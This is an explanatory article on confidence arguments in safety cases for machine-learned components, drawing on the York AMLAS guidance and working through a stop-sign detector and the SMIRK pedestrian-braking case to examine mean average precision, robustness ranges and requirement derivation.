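# Confidence arguments for machine-learned models: how a safety case supports claims of performance, robustness and interpretability

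## What a confidence argument is and what it says about a model

A confidence argument is a supporting argument, with its own evidence, for trusting an item that a safety case relies on, such as a data set, a test result or a machine-learned model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

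To decide whether to trust a machine-learned model, a reviewer of its safety case has to look at the data and the training as well as the finished model. Developers of ordinary software specify in detail what the program must do and then write code that does it, so a reviewer can compare the code with the specification. Developers of a machine-learned model collect examples, such as photographs with the road signs labelled, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The examples largely take the place of the detailed specification.

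Paterson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stop-sign detector for an automated vehicle. A camera supplies video frames, the detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, and other software decides whether to brake. If the detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign where there is none, the vehicle may stop and the car behind may hit it. The harm from either error depends on the vehicle, the roads and the rest of the software, so nobody can call the detector safe or unsafe on its own.

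### The notation

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a system of boxes and arrows defined in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group. The drawing is a tree with the overall claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

In GSN, the claim that the stop-sign model satisfies its safety requirements on UK roads is a *goal*, a statement that is either true or false and needs support. *Context* elements beside the goal define its terms: a description of the roads and the weather, the list of requirements, the version of the model, and the data. A *strategy* below the goal explains how the author has split it, here into one smaller goal for each kind of requirement. One smaller goal is that the model reaches a mean average precision of at least 0.90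 on stop signs. (Mean average precision is a score that reflects how many signs a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places the boxes.) The other is that the model maintains that figure through stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and lighting, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Each smaller goal has a *solution* under it, which in GSN means a piece of evidence, here a test report. The author can also attach assumptions and justifications to any step that needs them.

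An *assurance claim point* is a small black square in the drawing that marks where the author must provide a confidence argument. The stop-sign example would have one at the context element for the model, one at the data and one at the test report, because the tree depends on all three. The idea comes from a 2011 paper by Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and two co-authors. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to the third version of the standard in May 2021.

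Engineers also draw *patterns*, which are trees with blanks in curly brackets for the details of a particular system. A pattern saves work and spreads good practice, but it can do harm if someone uses it for a system it does not suit.

### The main claim and the confidence claim

The separation between the two kinds of claim comes from *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020). The main claim in the paper's argument pattern is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating environment. Engineers derive these requirements from the safety requirements on the whole system and state them in terms they can measure on the model. High accuracy in general therefore supports the main claim only if the requirements include it.

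A confidence claim is about the items that the main claim depends on. It states that certain activities gave an item the properties it needs for the safety case to rely on it. Picardi and colleagues place six claim points in their pattern, one each for the ML safety requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results.

To see why the second claim matters, suppose that the stop-sign model scores 0.93 (an invented figure) where the requirement is 0.90. The developers may have tried dozens of versions and kept the one that did best on the images used for scoring, in which case part of the score is luck. The images may contain hardly any heavy rain. Paterson and colleagues include this shortage in their example, along with pictures from Germany showing signs that do not occur on UK roads. Or the people who drew the boxes may have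 treated half-hidden signs inconsistently. A reviewer who has only the score cannot tell any of these cases from a sound result.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which had very high reported accuracy although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. A hospital that treats women cannot assume that the model will be as accurate for them. A measured error rate also depends partly on the labels. In a study by Krause and colleagues on diagnosis from retinal images, which AMLAS also cites, the same model's error rate fell by 30% in relative terms when the researchers replaced labels that three specialists had settled by majority vote with labels that they had settled by adjudication.

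If the confidence argument for a model includes the claim that the model performs well, it overlaps with the main claim, but the supporting evidence is different. Evidence for the main claim comes mostly from testing the finished model, while evidence for the confidence claim comes mostly from how the developers made it: what they tried, what went wrong and what they did about it. Hawkins and colleagues justify asking for both by analogy with ordinary software, where assessors want assurance about the development process as well as test results. The analogy seems fair. No test set covers every road and every kind of weather, so a reviewer needs some reason to expect that good results will carry over to untested cases. A careful process doesn't replace testing, though, because a team can do everything properly and still produce a model that fails.

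### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence for a confidence argument is a by-product of development, so whoever writes the argument needs to know the order of the development work. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides that work into four stages.

In *data management*, the developers collect samples, put them into a consistent form, label them and analyse them. Where samples are missing, or would be too costly or dangerous to collect, the developers use *data augmentation*, which adds altered or synthetic samples. For the stop-sign detector, they add artificial images of heavy rain.

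In *model learning* the developers choose a type of model and train it on pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y the correct output. The theory assumes an unknown function f with y = f(x), and training aims to find a function h that is close to f. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, such as the weights in a neural network, to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs of h are from the correct ones. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that govern this process, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. The developers choose the hyperparameters, by hand or with a search program, so they can be asked to justify them.

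A small loss on the training pairs is easy to get and proves little, because h may have learned incidental features of those particular images. The developers want h to generalise, meaning to produce good outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.

In *model verification*, a team tests the finished model on new inputs and sometimes proves mathematically that it has a certain property. In *model deployment*, engineers build the model into the system, monitor it in use and manage updates. The order is not strict, as the team may have to go back and collect more data after a failed test. Picardi and colleagues add a stage at the start, in which engineers work out the ML safety requirements.

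The development data consist of the training and validation data in the table below, which developers often split afresh several times.

| Data set | Who holds it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers | Fitting the parameters |
| Validation data | Developers | Comparing models and hyperparameter settings during training |
| Internal test data | Developers | Measuring a candidate model after training |
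| Verification data | Separate assurance team | Checking the final model |

The term "validation" can mislead software engineers, who use it to mean an independent check that a system meets its users' needs. In machine learning, the developers do validation themselves, repeatedly, to tune the training. A "validation result" in a model's documentation is therefore the weakest of the three kinds of test result.

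Whenever developers change a model in response to a result, they fit it a little to the data that produced the result, which makes those data weaker evidence. This also happens with internal test data, because developers revise the model after a bad result, so Picardi and colleagues no longer count those data as independent at the verification stage. The assurance team therefore gathers its own data set and keeps it from the developers until the model is final.

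The assurance team also deliberately tests the model on difficult cases. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues would add images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Unlike the development data, the verification data need not be balanced or complete, and it will tend to over-represent difficult cases. A score on this data is therefore evidence about how the detector performs in hard conditions, but a poor estimate of how often it fails on an average day.

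### The properties a model should have

Ashmore and colleagues call the properties that matter for assurance *desiderata*, and for a model they list four.

A model is *performant* if it does well on quantitative measures when operating inside a system. These include standard measures, such as the share of correct classifications, and others that take account of the system and its surroundings. It is *robust* if it performs well when the inputs in use differ from those in the training data, whether because of the environment (a flooded road) or the system itself (a failed sensor). It is *reusable* if all or part of it can be used in a system it was not originally intended for. For example, parts of a face-recognition network from a login system could help detect a tired operator. It is *interpretable* to the extent that it can produce material that helps people analyse its outputs and the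 decisions based on them. A decision tree, for instance, might yield a short account of why a vehicle handed control back to its driver.

The list of four properties came from a survey of published methods, whose journal version appeared in 2021. It is a sensible starting list that people in the field have tried to use, but it is not based on a hazard analysis and is not guaranteed to cover everything that could go wrong with a particular model.

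Picardi and colleagues kept performant, robust and interpretable but dropped reusable, saying only that the first three are the most relevant to safety assurance. The likely reason is that a safety case concerns one use in one environment, and whether the model might be useful elsewhere doesn't affect its safety in that use. Reusability mainly saves money on training. However, Ashmore and colleagues warn that a model built from an older one can inherit its faults, and the developers in the stop-sign example start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. Inherited faults threaten the claims that the new model is performant and robust, so the confidence argument still covers them even though it leaves out reusability.

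Of the three remaining properties, only performance and robustness need requirements in every case under the later York guidance. Hawkins and colleagues allow an interpretability requirement only where the developers can link it to a safety outcome, and the stop-sign example has none. They also define robustness slightly more narrowly, limiting it to inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data. Under that definition, the developers need not argue that the detector copes with scenes unlike any in its training data, and someone else has to make sure that the vehicle stays safe in them.

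### The York work from 2019 to 2025

The approach developed in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. In 2019 Chiara Picardi and three colleagues published a first pattern, for medical diagnosis systems, and *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, by Picardi and Habli, described the experience of building an assurance case for one such system. The 2019 pattern showed that confidence arguments were needed but gave little detail about what they should contain. The 2020 paper provided a pattern for these arguments, and Ward and Habli (2020) added one for interpretability in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The university announced the full AMLAS guidance on 4 February 2021, in *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components*. The journal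 paper with the stop-sign example came out in 2025.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled data before they go into service. Generative models such as large language models are outside Paterson and colleagues' main concern. They list independent or partly independent applications of AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system. These applications are evidence that engineers can build safety cases with AMLAS, but none was designed to test whether the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

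The layout of the argument changed between 2020 and 2021. In the 2020 pattern, the confidence argument for the model contains the claims that it is performant, robust and interpretable. AMLAS moves performance and robustness into the main argument, as kinds of ML safety requirement, and uses the claim point on the model to address whether the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. It is reasonable to fill the 2020 layout with evidence from AMLAS activities, but anyone who does so has to keep track of which claim each piece of evidence supports.

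## Laying out the claims, activities and evidence

Picardi and colleagues use one pattern for every confidence argument, whether the item is a data set, a list of requirements, a set of test results or a model. Its top claim is that certain *activities* ensure certain *desiderata* for a certain *item*. The writer of a safety case fills in these three terms, then develops the argument below the claim.

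1. Name the item, precisely enough that a reviewer can find the same version of it.
2. List the properties that the item should have.
3. For each property, claim that the item has it.
4. Below each of those claims, claim that a particular activity secured the property.
5. Attach the evidence that the activity left behind.

The properties depend on the item. For Picardi and colleagues, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, while verification results should be comprehensive, comprehensible and contextually relevant. Results are contextually relevant if the tests correspond to situations that can occur where the system operates.

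One of their short examples concerns a medical model that has to read scans from UK hospitals. The item is the training data and the property is completeness. The developers make completeness checkable by requiring the data to include scans from all four models of MRI machine in use in UK hospitals. The evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. A reviewer can confirm this by counting, which is a strength. However, the wording is too loose, because a set with ten thousand scans from three of the machines and one from the fourth would pass.

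The pattern also has two assurance claim points of its own, numbered 7 and 8, so a confidence argument can itself need a confidence argument. Picardi and colleagues do not explain in their text what these two should cover. They do stress that the list of properties must be sufficient, but the argument takes both that list and the list of activities as given, so justifying both is sensible. For the stop-sign detector, this would mean explaining why performant, robust and interpretable are enough, and why these activities are the ones that matter.

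### The example for a model

Picardi and colleagues then fill in the pattern for a model. The top claim is that the model-learning activities achieve the three properties. These activities are choosing the type of model, training it, selecting hyperparameters and *transfer learning*, which starts from a model already trained for another task. Ten smaller claims support the three properties.

Four of them concern performance:

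- The measures suit the ML safety requirement.
- The training process ensures that the model has the required performance.
- The selection and tuning of hyperparameters ensure the same thing.
- The model satisfies the performance measures.

The last claim is the only one for which the example names evidence, a model performance report that the developers write after running the model on the internal test data. The claim is loosely worded, because a model can't satisfy a measure, only a required value on that measure. In the stop-sign case, the author should claim that a named version of the model achieves a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs in a named test set.

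Three claims concern robustness:

- The training process ensures that the model is robust enough to real-world situations.
- Augmenting the training data has improved the model's robustness.
- The developers have identified real-world situations to which the model is not robust.

Evidence of improvement and lists of weak situations support a claim of robustness less than they seem to. Suppose that augmentation raises the stop-sign score in heavy rain from 0.70 to 0.82 (invented figures). The claim of improvement is true, but the detector still falls short of 0.90. A list of weak situations is useful, but it counts against robustness until someone shows that the vehicle avoids those situations or copes with them in another way.

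The robustness claims include no equivalent of the performance report, that is, no claim that the model reached a required value in difficult conditions. An author who copies the example should add one. Picardi and colleagues give a good template elsewhere in the same paper, where they require a classifier to be at least 98% accurate when the camera lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm. The developers add synthetic scratches to the training images, then test the model on images taken through lenses physically scratched in a laboratory.

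The remaining three claims concern interpretability:

- The interpretability requirements are correct.
- The training process ensures that the model is transparent enough to support them.
- An evaluation demonstrates that the model meets them.

This is the tidiest group, since it covers what people need from the model, what the developers did about it and whether it worked.

The list of activities doesn't quite match the claims below it. None of the ten claims covers the choice of model type or transfer learning, and augmentation supports a claim but isn't on the list. Because the stop-sign detector uses transfer learning, its safety case would need an additional claim that the developers looked for faults inherited from the truck network, along with the results.

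### Matching activities to evidence

A survey by Ashmore and colleagues can help an author choose activities. It matches thirteen methods to the activities they belong to and the properties they support, fully or in part. Ashmore and colleagues list hyperparameter optimisation and augmentation as supporting both performance and robustness, but Picardi and colleagues use each only once in their example. An author can put one activity under two properties, but then needs evidence of its effect on each.

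Regularisation and early stopping support only robustness. Regularisation discourages needlessly complicated models, and early stopping ends training when the error on validation data starts to rise. Choosing a simpler model supports robustness fully but performance and interpretability only in part. Few methods support interpretability, and those that do typically restrict the type of model. These ratings reflect what a method can do in general, so they are a reason to try it but don't show that it worked on a particular model.

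Most of the evidence about training comes from the *development log*, where the developers record each change to the training process, the problem that prompted it and why they chose it. Picardi and colleagues give the example of overfitting, in which a model does well on the training data but poorly elsewhere. The developers tackle it with dropout, which ignores a different part of the network at each training step.

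The table below goes through the ten claims. Its third column separates claims about the process from claims about the finished model. Two claims are instead about whether the developers chose the right target.

| Property | Activity | What the claim is about | Evidence left behind | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performant | Choosing measures | Target | A note linking each measure to an ML safety requirement | Could a model score well on this and still cause the harm? |
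| Performant | Training | Process | Development log, training code | Does the loss penalise dangerous errors more than harmless ones? |
| Performant | Selecting hyperparameters | Process | Settings tried, with their validation scores | How many settings did the developers try, and on which data did they compare them? |
| Performant | Performance analysis | Finished model | Model performance report | Is this the version that will go into the vehicle? |
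| Robust | Training | Process | Log entries on overfitting and the remedies | Did the problem go away after the change? |
| Robust | Augmenting the data | Process, and its effect on the model | Record of the added samples, scores with and without them | Did the score improve on real rain, or only on artificial rain? |
| Robust | Looking for weak situations | Finished model | List of conditions in which the model falls short | Who deals with each condition on the list? |
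| Interpretable | Setting requirements | Target | A requirement that names the user and the decision | Who needs the explanation, and what will they do with it? |
| Interpretable | Training | Process | Log entry on the choice of model and its cost in accuracy | Does the explanation reflect what the model computes? |
| Interpretable | Evaluation | Finished model | Results of a trial or a measurement | Did the people in the trial resemble the real users? |

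### What a process can ensure

Half of the ten claims are that some activity *ensures* or has improved a property. Taken literally, "ensures" is too strong for machine learning. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, developers train many candidate models, which all differ because training involves chance. They then use the internal test data to find the candidates that meet the requirements. This step would be unnecessary if the training process ensured that a model met them.

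*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a claim is a true-or-false statement about limits on a property's values and limits on the uncertainty that the values fall within those limits. "The model scores at least 0.90 on this test set" comes close to meeting this definition, and would come closer with a margin of error. "Hyperparameter selection ensures the required performance" does not come close, because it combines what the developers did, a result, and an assumption that the first caused the second.

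Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, have a device for the missing link. They add a *side claim* to each step, which justifies why the evidence or the smaller claims support the larger one. They admit that they often leave side claims out for brevity, but they expect a real safety case to include them. With a side claim, the hyperparameter entry for the stop-sign detector could look like this (the figures are invented):

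- The developers compared 60 settings on the validation data and kept the best one. The evidence is the development log.
- The resulting model scores 0.93 on the internal test data. The evidence is the performance report.
- The developers did not use the internal test data to choose the setting, so the choice did not inflate the score. The evidence is the record of who used which data, and when.

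Now a reviewer can challenge each statement separately. If the reviewer finds in the log that the developers looked at the internal test data after every tenth setting, the score is still 0.93, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model will do on new images.

Evidence about the process still has some value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the models from careful teams meet a requirement, compared with 40% of those from careless teams. Suppose also that a test passes 95% of the models that meet the requirement and 20% of those that don't. An author will rarely have real numbers for these rates.

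| | Chance that the model meets the requirement, before testing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| Careless team | 40% | 76% | 4% |

Of the careful team's models, 76% are good and pass the test, while 4% are bad and pass, so a model that passes has a 0.76 ÷ 0.80 = 95% chance of being good. For the careless team, that chance is only 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 76%. But if the careful team's model fails, its chance of being good drops to 20%, well below that of an untested model from the careless team. A good process makes the property more likely and gives more weight to a good test result, but it can't make up for a bad result.

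Authors also sometimes support a requirement about the development process with evidence about the model. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, a vehicle's perception system classifies what it sees. Mistaking an adult for a child is less serious than mistaking an adult for a tree, so the ML requirement is that the cost function used in training should reflect the difference. As evidence, they list performance figures based on which classes the model confuses. These figures matter more for safety than the cost function does, but they don't show that the developers met the requirement as written, because a model trained with an ordinary cost function might also confuse few adults with trees. To check the cost function, a reviewer has to look at the training code.

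Bloomfield and colleagues divide the argument for a machine-learned sensor along similar lines. One branch covers confidence from real and simulated trials, and the other covers confidence from the development lifecycle and its associated checks. This division makes it easy to see when the argument relies entirely on one branch. Picardi and colleagues place both kinds of evidence together under each property, so whoever writes the safety case has to label them.

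### Augmentation and the data team

Augmentation is awkward to place because developers do it during data management, but the claim it supports is about the model. Ashmore and colleagues describe it as a data management activity and also list it among the methods for model learning, under training.

In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use the synthetic images of heavy rain to support the requirement that the data samples represent each viable combination of conditions. An author can then reasonably claim that the data set covers heavy rain, but claiming that the detector works in heavy rain requires a test. Hawkins and colleagues hold that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and that an author can claim at most that the data make such a model possible.

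Whoever writes the model's confidence argument needs a record that somebody else may hold. The people who generate the synthetic rain record their work in a data generation log, and the people who train the model keep the development log. The writer should make sure that both logs refer to the same version of the data. If the data team later improves the synthetic rain, the old comparison of scores no longer supports a claim about a model trained on the new images, and the developers have to repeat the comparison.

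### How AMLAS changed the argument

AMLAS, the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, keeps most of this material but arranges it differently. The top claim of its model-learning argument is that the development of the model is sufficient, and two claims support it. The first is that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. The safety case's author supports this claim with the test results and must justify why they are good enough. The second is that the development approach is sufficient. To support it, the author claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are all appropriate, with the development log as evidence for each.

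This is an improvement in one respect, because the author no longer has to claim that a process ensures a property. "Appropriate" is a weaker claim that a log can support, but it is also vaguer, so a reviewer will have to ask what would have made a choice inappropriate. The 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues has the same structure.

| Claim in the 2020 example | What happened to it in AMLAS |
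|---|---|
| The measures suit the requirement | Moved to the requirements argument, as part of a claim that the ML safety requirements are valid |
| The training process ensures the property | Reworded as a claim that the development process is appropriate |
| Hyperparameter selection ensures performance | Reworded as a claim that the model parameters are appropriate |
| The model satisfies the performance measures | Kept, and widened to all the ML safety requirements |
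| Augmentation has improved robustness | Dropped as a claim about the model; augmentation now supports claims about the data |
| The developers have identified weak situations | Dropped from the model-learning argument; the assurance team looks for them during verification |
| The three interpretability claims | Dropped as standard claims |
| No equivalent | Added: the type of model is appropriate |

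Hawkins and colleagues describe how developers tune hyperparameters to produce candidate models, and then make the claim about the "parameters" of the selected model. A neural network's parameters are usually its weights, which nobody chooses by hand, so an author who adopts this claim should state that it covers the hyperparameters.

In AMLAS, the argument about data still has separate claims for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, but the argument about the model is no longer divided by desiderata. The old list of model desiderata appears only in one passage of the 2025 paper, where Paterson and colleagues describe a practical need for components that are "performant, robust, reusable and interpretable". They mention these as wider considerations that influence design decisions alongside safety, and they ask developers to show that such decisions do not compromise the safety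 requirements. For example, a team that reuses an old network to save money would have to show that the detector still finds enough stop signs.

Both versions of AMLAS make only performance and robustness requirements mandatory, so an author who follows them can leave out interpretability if the system's safety doesn't depend on it. The 2020 layout already includes a claim about interpretability, so an author who uses it must either support the claim or remove it and explain why.

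## Deriving the requirements the model must meet

A claim that the stop-sign detector is "sufficiently robust" means little without a figure for how much robustness is sufficient, and that figure has to come from the harm the vehicle could do. Picardi and colleagues want the confidence argument for the ML safety requirements to show that those requirements keep the intent of the system's safety requirements, are complete and are unambiguous. The published stop-sign requirements have gaps in all three respects.

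### From the hazard to the detector

Paterson and colleagues begin with the requirement that the vehicle obey all traffic signs, then narrow it to stop signs. Their derivation for missed signs goes roughly like this:

1. Decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Divide by the number of stop signs the vehicle will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
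3. Work out how many video frames will show each sign, and in how many of them the braking software needs a detection.
4. Work out how far away the sign can be when the vehicle has to start braking, given its top speed and the worst road conditions.

They give only the result, not the figures for these steps. The detector must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. In each frame, the chance that it reports a non-existent stop sign on the planned route must be below 1%. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

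Without the intermediate figures, nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. As an invented example, suppose the vehicle meets 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles and the safety team accepts one missed sign every 100,000 miles. The vehicle meets 5,000 signs over that distance, so the acceptable chance of missing a sign is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%.

The team also has to justify its starting figure. Hawkins and colleagues suggest drawing on the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of domain experts. They also want the figure to account for the rest of the system, since a second sensor or a human supervisor may reduce what the model has to achieve.

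*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how a human supervisor affects the requirements. It presents a safety case built with AMLAS for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK's developers rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than braking needlessly, but a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian and has almost no chance to counteract sudden, needless braking. The developers therefore allow the model to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to give false detections within 80 metres in only 0.1% of images. A vehicle with no driver would need a much lower limit on misses.

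SMIRK also shows how a project can reuse a threshold without deriving it. Its requirement for 93% accuracy comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. The developers checked the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but a feasible threshold may still be unsafe. Copying the figures for the stop-sign detector would carry the same risk.

### Mean average precision

Paterson and colleagues turn the three requirements on the detector into the model's only performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Whether this is a fair translation depends on how the score works.

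An object detector gives each box a confidence score. The developers choose a *threshold*, and the detector reports only the boxes that score above it. *Recall* is the share of real signs that the detector reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are right. Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the detector reports more boxes, but it usually lowers precision.

To decide whether a box is right, testers compare it with the box a person drew around the sign. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Testers often count a box as right if its IoU is at least 0.5.

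*Average precision* combines the results from many thresholds. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the formula

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the n-th threshold. Each precision value counts in proportion to the extra recall gained at that threshold. The *mean* is usually an average over classes of object, such as different road signs. However, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out, people also use "mAP" for an average over different IoU limits. The PASCAL VOC benchmark uses a single limit of 0.5, while the COCO benchmark averages over limits from 0.5 to 0.95, which is harder. A requirement of 0.90 is therefore ambiguous until the author adds the IoU rule.

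### Why 0.90 doesn't guarantee the other figures

Average precision describes a detector across all confidence thresholds, but the vehicle will use a single threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* and *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) point out that the score doesn't indicate which threshold to use. The table below gives results for an invented detector on 10,000 frames, half of which contain one stop sign each. All its false detections are in the other half, at most one per frame.

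| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Signs missed, per frame with a sign | False detections, per frame without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 4% | 24% |

The average precision is 0.60 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.94, so the detector comfortably passes. But it doesn't meet both the 95% and the 1% requirement at any of the three thresholds. At the two higher thresholds it misses too many signs, and at the lowest it reports far too many false ones.

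Precision also depends on the share of test images that contain a sign. At the middle threshold, 99% of the detector's reports are right when half the frames contain a sign. On a road where one frame in 1,000 contains a sign, the same detector's precision would fall to 9%, or about ten false reports for every true one.

SMIRK's results show the same problem in a working system. The developers chose a threshold of 0.448 because it met the limit on false detections in the validation data. On the internal test data, the average precision for pedestrians within 80 metres was 0.995, yet the model gave false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit. The test data contained cones and spheres, which the development data lacked, and the model classified some of them as pedestrians. The developers needed a separate anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, to reduce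 the rate of false detections to 0.012%.

A high average precision can hide missed detections. When SMIRK's developers looked only at pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, the average precision was still 0.92, but the model missed 22% of them. This result would have met a requirement of 0.90 average precision.

The position requirement doesn't carry over well either. As *One Metric to Measure them All* notes, average precision treats a perfect box and one that only just reaches the IoU limit as equally good. This may not matter much for sideways errors. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and the detector's box is the right size, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a sideways error of 0.25 metres, well within the permitted 1.2 metres. But it can matter for distance. Suppose the vehicle uses the size of a sign's box to estimate how far away the sign is, and the box is 10% too small in each direction.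 The IoU is 0.81, which looks good, but the vehicle will judge a sign at 80 metres to be at 89 metres.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs a justification. They propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an IoU too poor for the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This is the wrong way round, because it would show that the model requirement is no stricter than necessary, not that it is strict enough. To show that it is strict enough, whoever writes the safety case has to show that any detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit would also fail the model requirement.

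A strict IoU rule can also penalise harmless errors. Many of SMIRK's remaining false positives on the verification data were detections of distant children whose predicted boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones, and braking for those children would have been right.

Paterson and colleagues say that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions for AMLAS. Later in the example, they compare candidate models directly on missed and false detections. The simplest fix is to keep both figures as requirements on the model, measured at the threshold the vehicle will use. Mean average precision can still be a useful target during development.

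### When errors cluster

Even a detector that meets the 95% requirement exactly may be dangerous, because a percentage of frames doesn't reveal which signs the detector missed.

If the camera takes 10 frames a second and the vehicle approaches at 16 metres a second (about 36 mph), the vehicle covers the last 80 metres in five seconds and each sign appears in 50 frames. A test with 1,000 signs has 50,000 frames, and the requirement allows the detector to miss 2,500 of them. The detector could miss two or three frames of each sign, which would hardly matter, or it could miss every frame of 50 signs, perhaps because those signs are faded or partly behind trees. In the second case, the vehicle would fail to detect one stop sign in twenty, which is 250 times the rate the safety team accepted in the earlier example.

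The false-detection requirement has a similar weakness. At 10 frames a second, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 1% allows about 360 false detections an hour. Suppose the braking software accepts a sign only after the detector has reported it in five of the last ten frames. If the false detections are independent, they will produce a false sign less than once in 1,000 hours. But if the detector mistakes certain advertising boards for stop signs and reports each one in 50 consecutive frames, the same 360 false detections will produce about seven false signs an hour.

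*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) relates a detector's misses in single frames to the risk of hitting a stopped car ahead. Using physics and simulation, the paper finds that losing track of the car for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can interrupt braking long enough to cause a collision. The tracking software in the study keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so the detector has to miss the car at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames before a crash is possible.

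In uncrowded scenes, Salay and colleagues' detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, a rate they raise to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000. If instead the 6.7% came entirely from cars that the detector never detected, the chance would be about 1 in 15. Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for typical cars, but they expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it, so unusual cars need a separate calculation.

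### Requirements per sign and per journey

The remedy is to count the events that can cause harm. For the stop-sign detector, the requirements could read as follows, again with invented figures:

- Of the stop signs on the planned path, the detector shall report at least 4,999 in 5,000 in five or more of the first ten frames within 80 metres.
- The detector and the tracking software together shall produce no more than one false stop sign in 1,000 hours of driving.
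- The detector shall meet both limits at the confidence threshold used in the vehicle.

The first of these also deals with timing. A vehicle travelling at 16 metres a second needs about 43 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. In more than half of the 50 frames, the vehicle is closer to the sign than that, too late for a gentle stop, but the original requirement gives these frames the same weight as the early ones. After ten frames, or one second, the vehicle is still 64 metres from the sign.

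Stricter requirements are harder to test, and testing a limit of 1 in 5,000 takes video of a very large number of signs. A team may have to settle for a weaker claim about the detector and rely on something else, such as a map of known stop signs, to cover the difference. Under AMLAS, the author must explain how they derived the model requirements from the system's requirements and name any system requirements that the model requirements don't fully cover. Those requirements go back to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

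SMIRK's developers require that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the model misses no pedestrian in more than one image. This limits brief gaps in detection, but the failures in the remaining 1% could all come from a few pedestrians whom the model never detects.

The results for this requirement also show why a team has to recheck every requirement after each change. On the verification data, the model alone failed in 0.13% of sequences. Adding the anomaly detector to fix false detections raised the figure to 2.3%, because it also rejected some real pedestrians. The system therefore fails the requirement on missed pedestrians as written, which allows 1%, although the table of results applies a limit of 3% and records a pass.

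### The conditions in which the requirements hold

Paterson and colleagues' robustness requirement applies the same 0.90 over these conditions:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

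The features come from an analysis of where the vehicle will operate, and the ranges come from talking to experts. The list of features and ranges makes "robust" far more specific, but it needs more detail before a tester can use it. "High" rain should have a figure in millimetres per hour, and fog should have a visibility in metres. Otherwise the developers and the assurance team may test different conditions under the same name.

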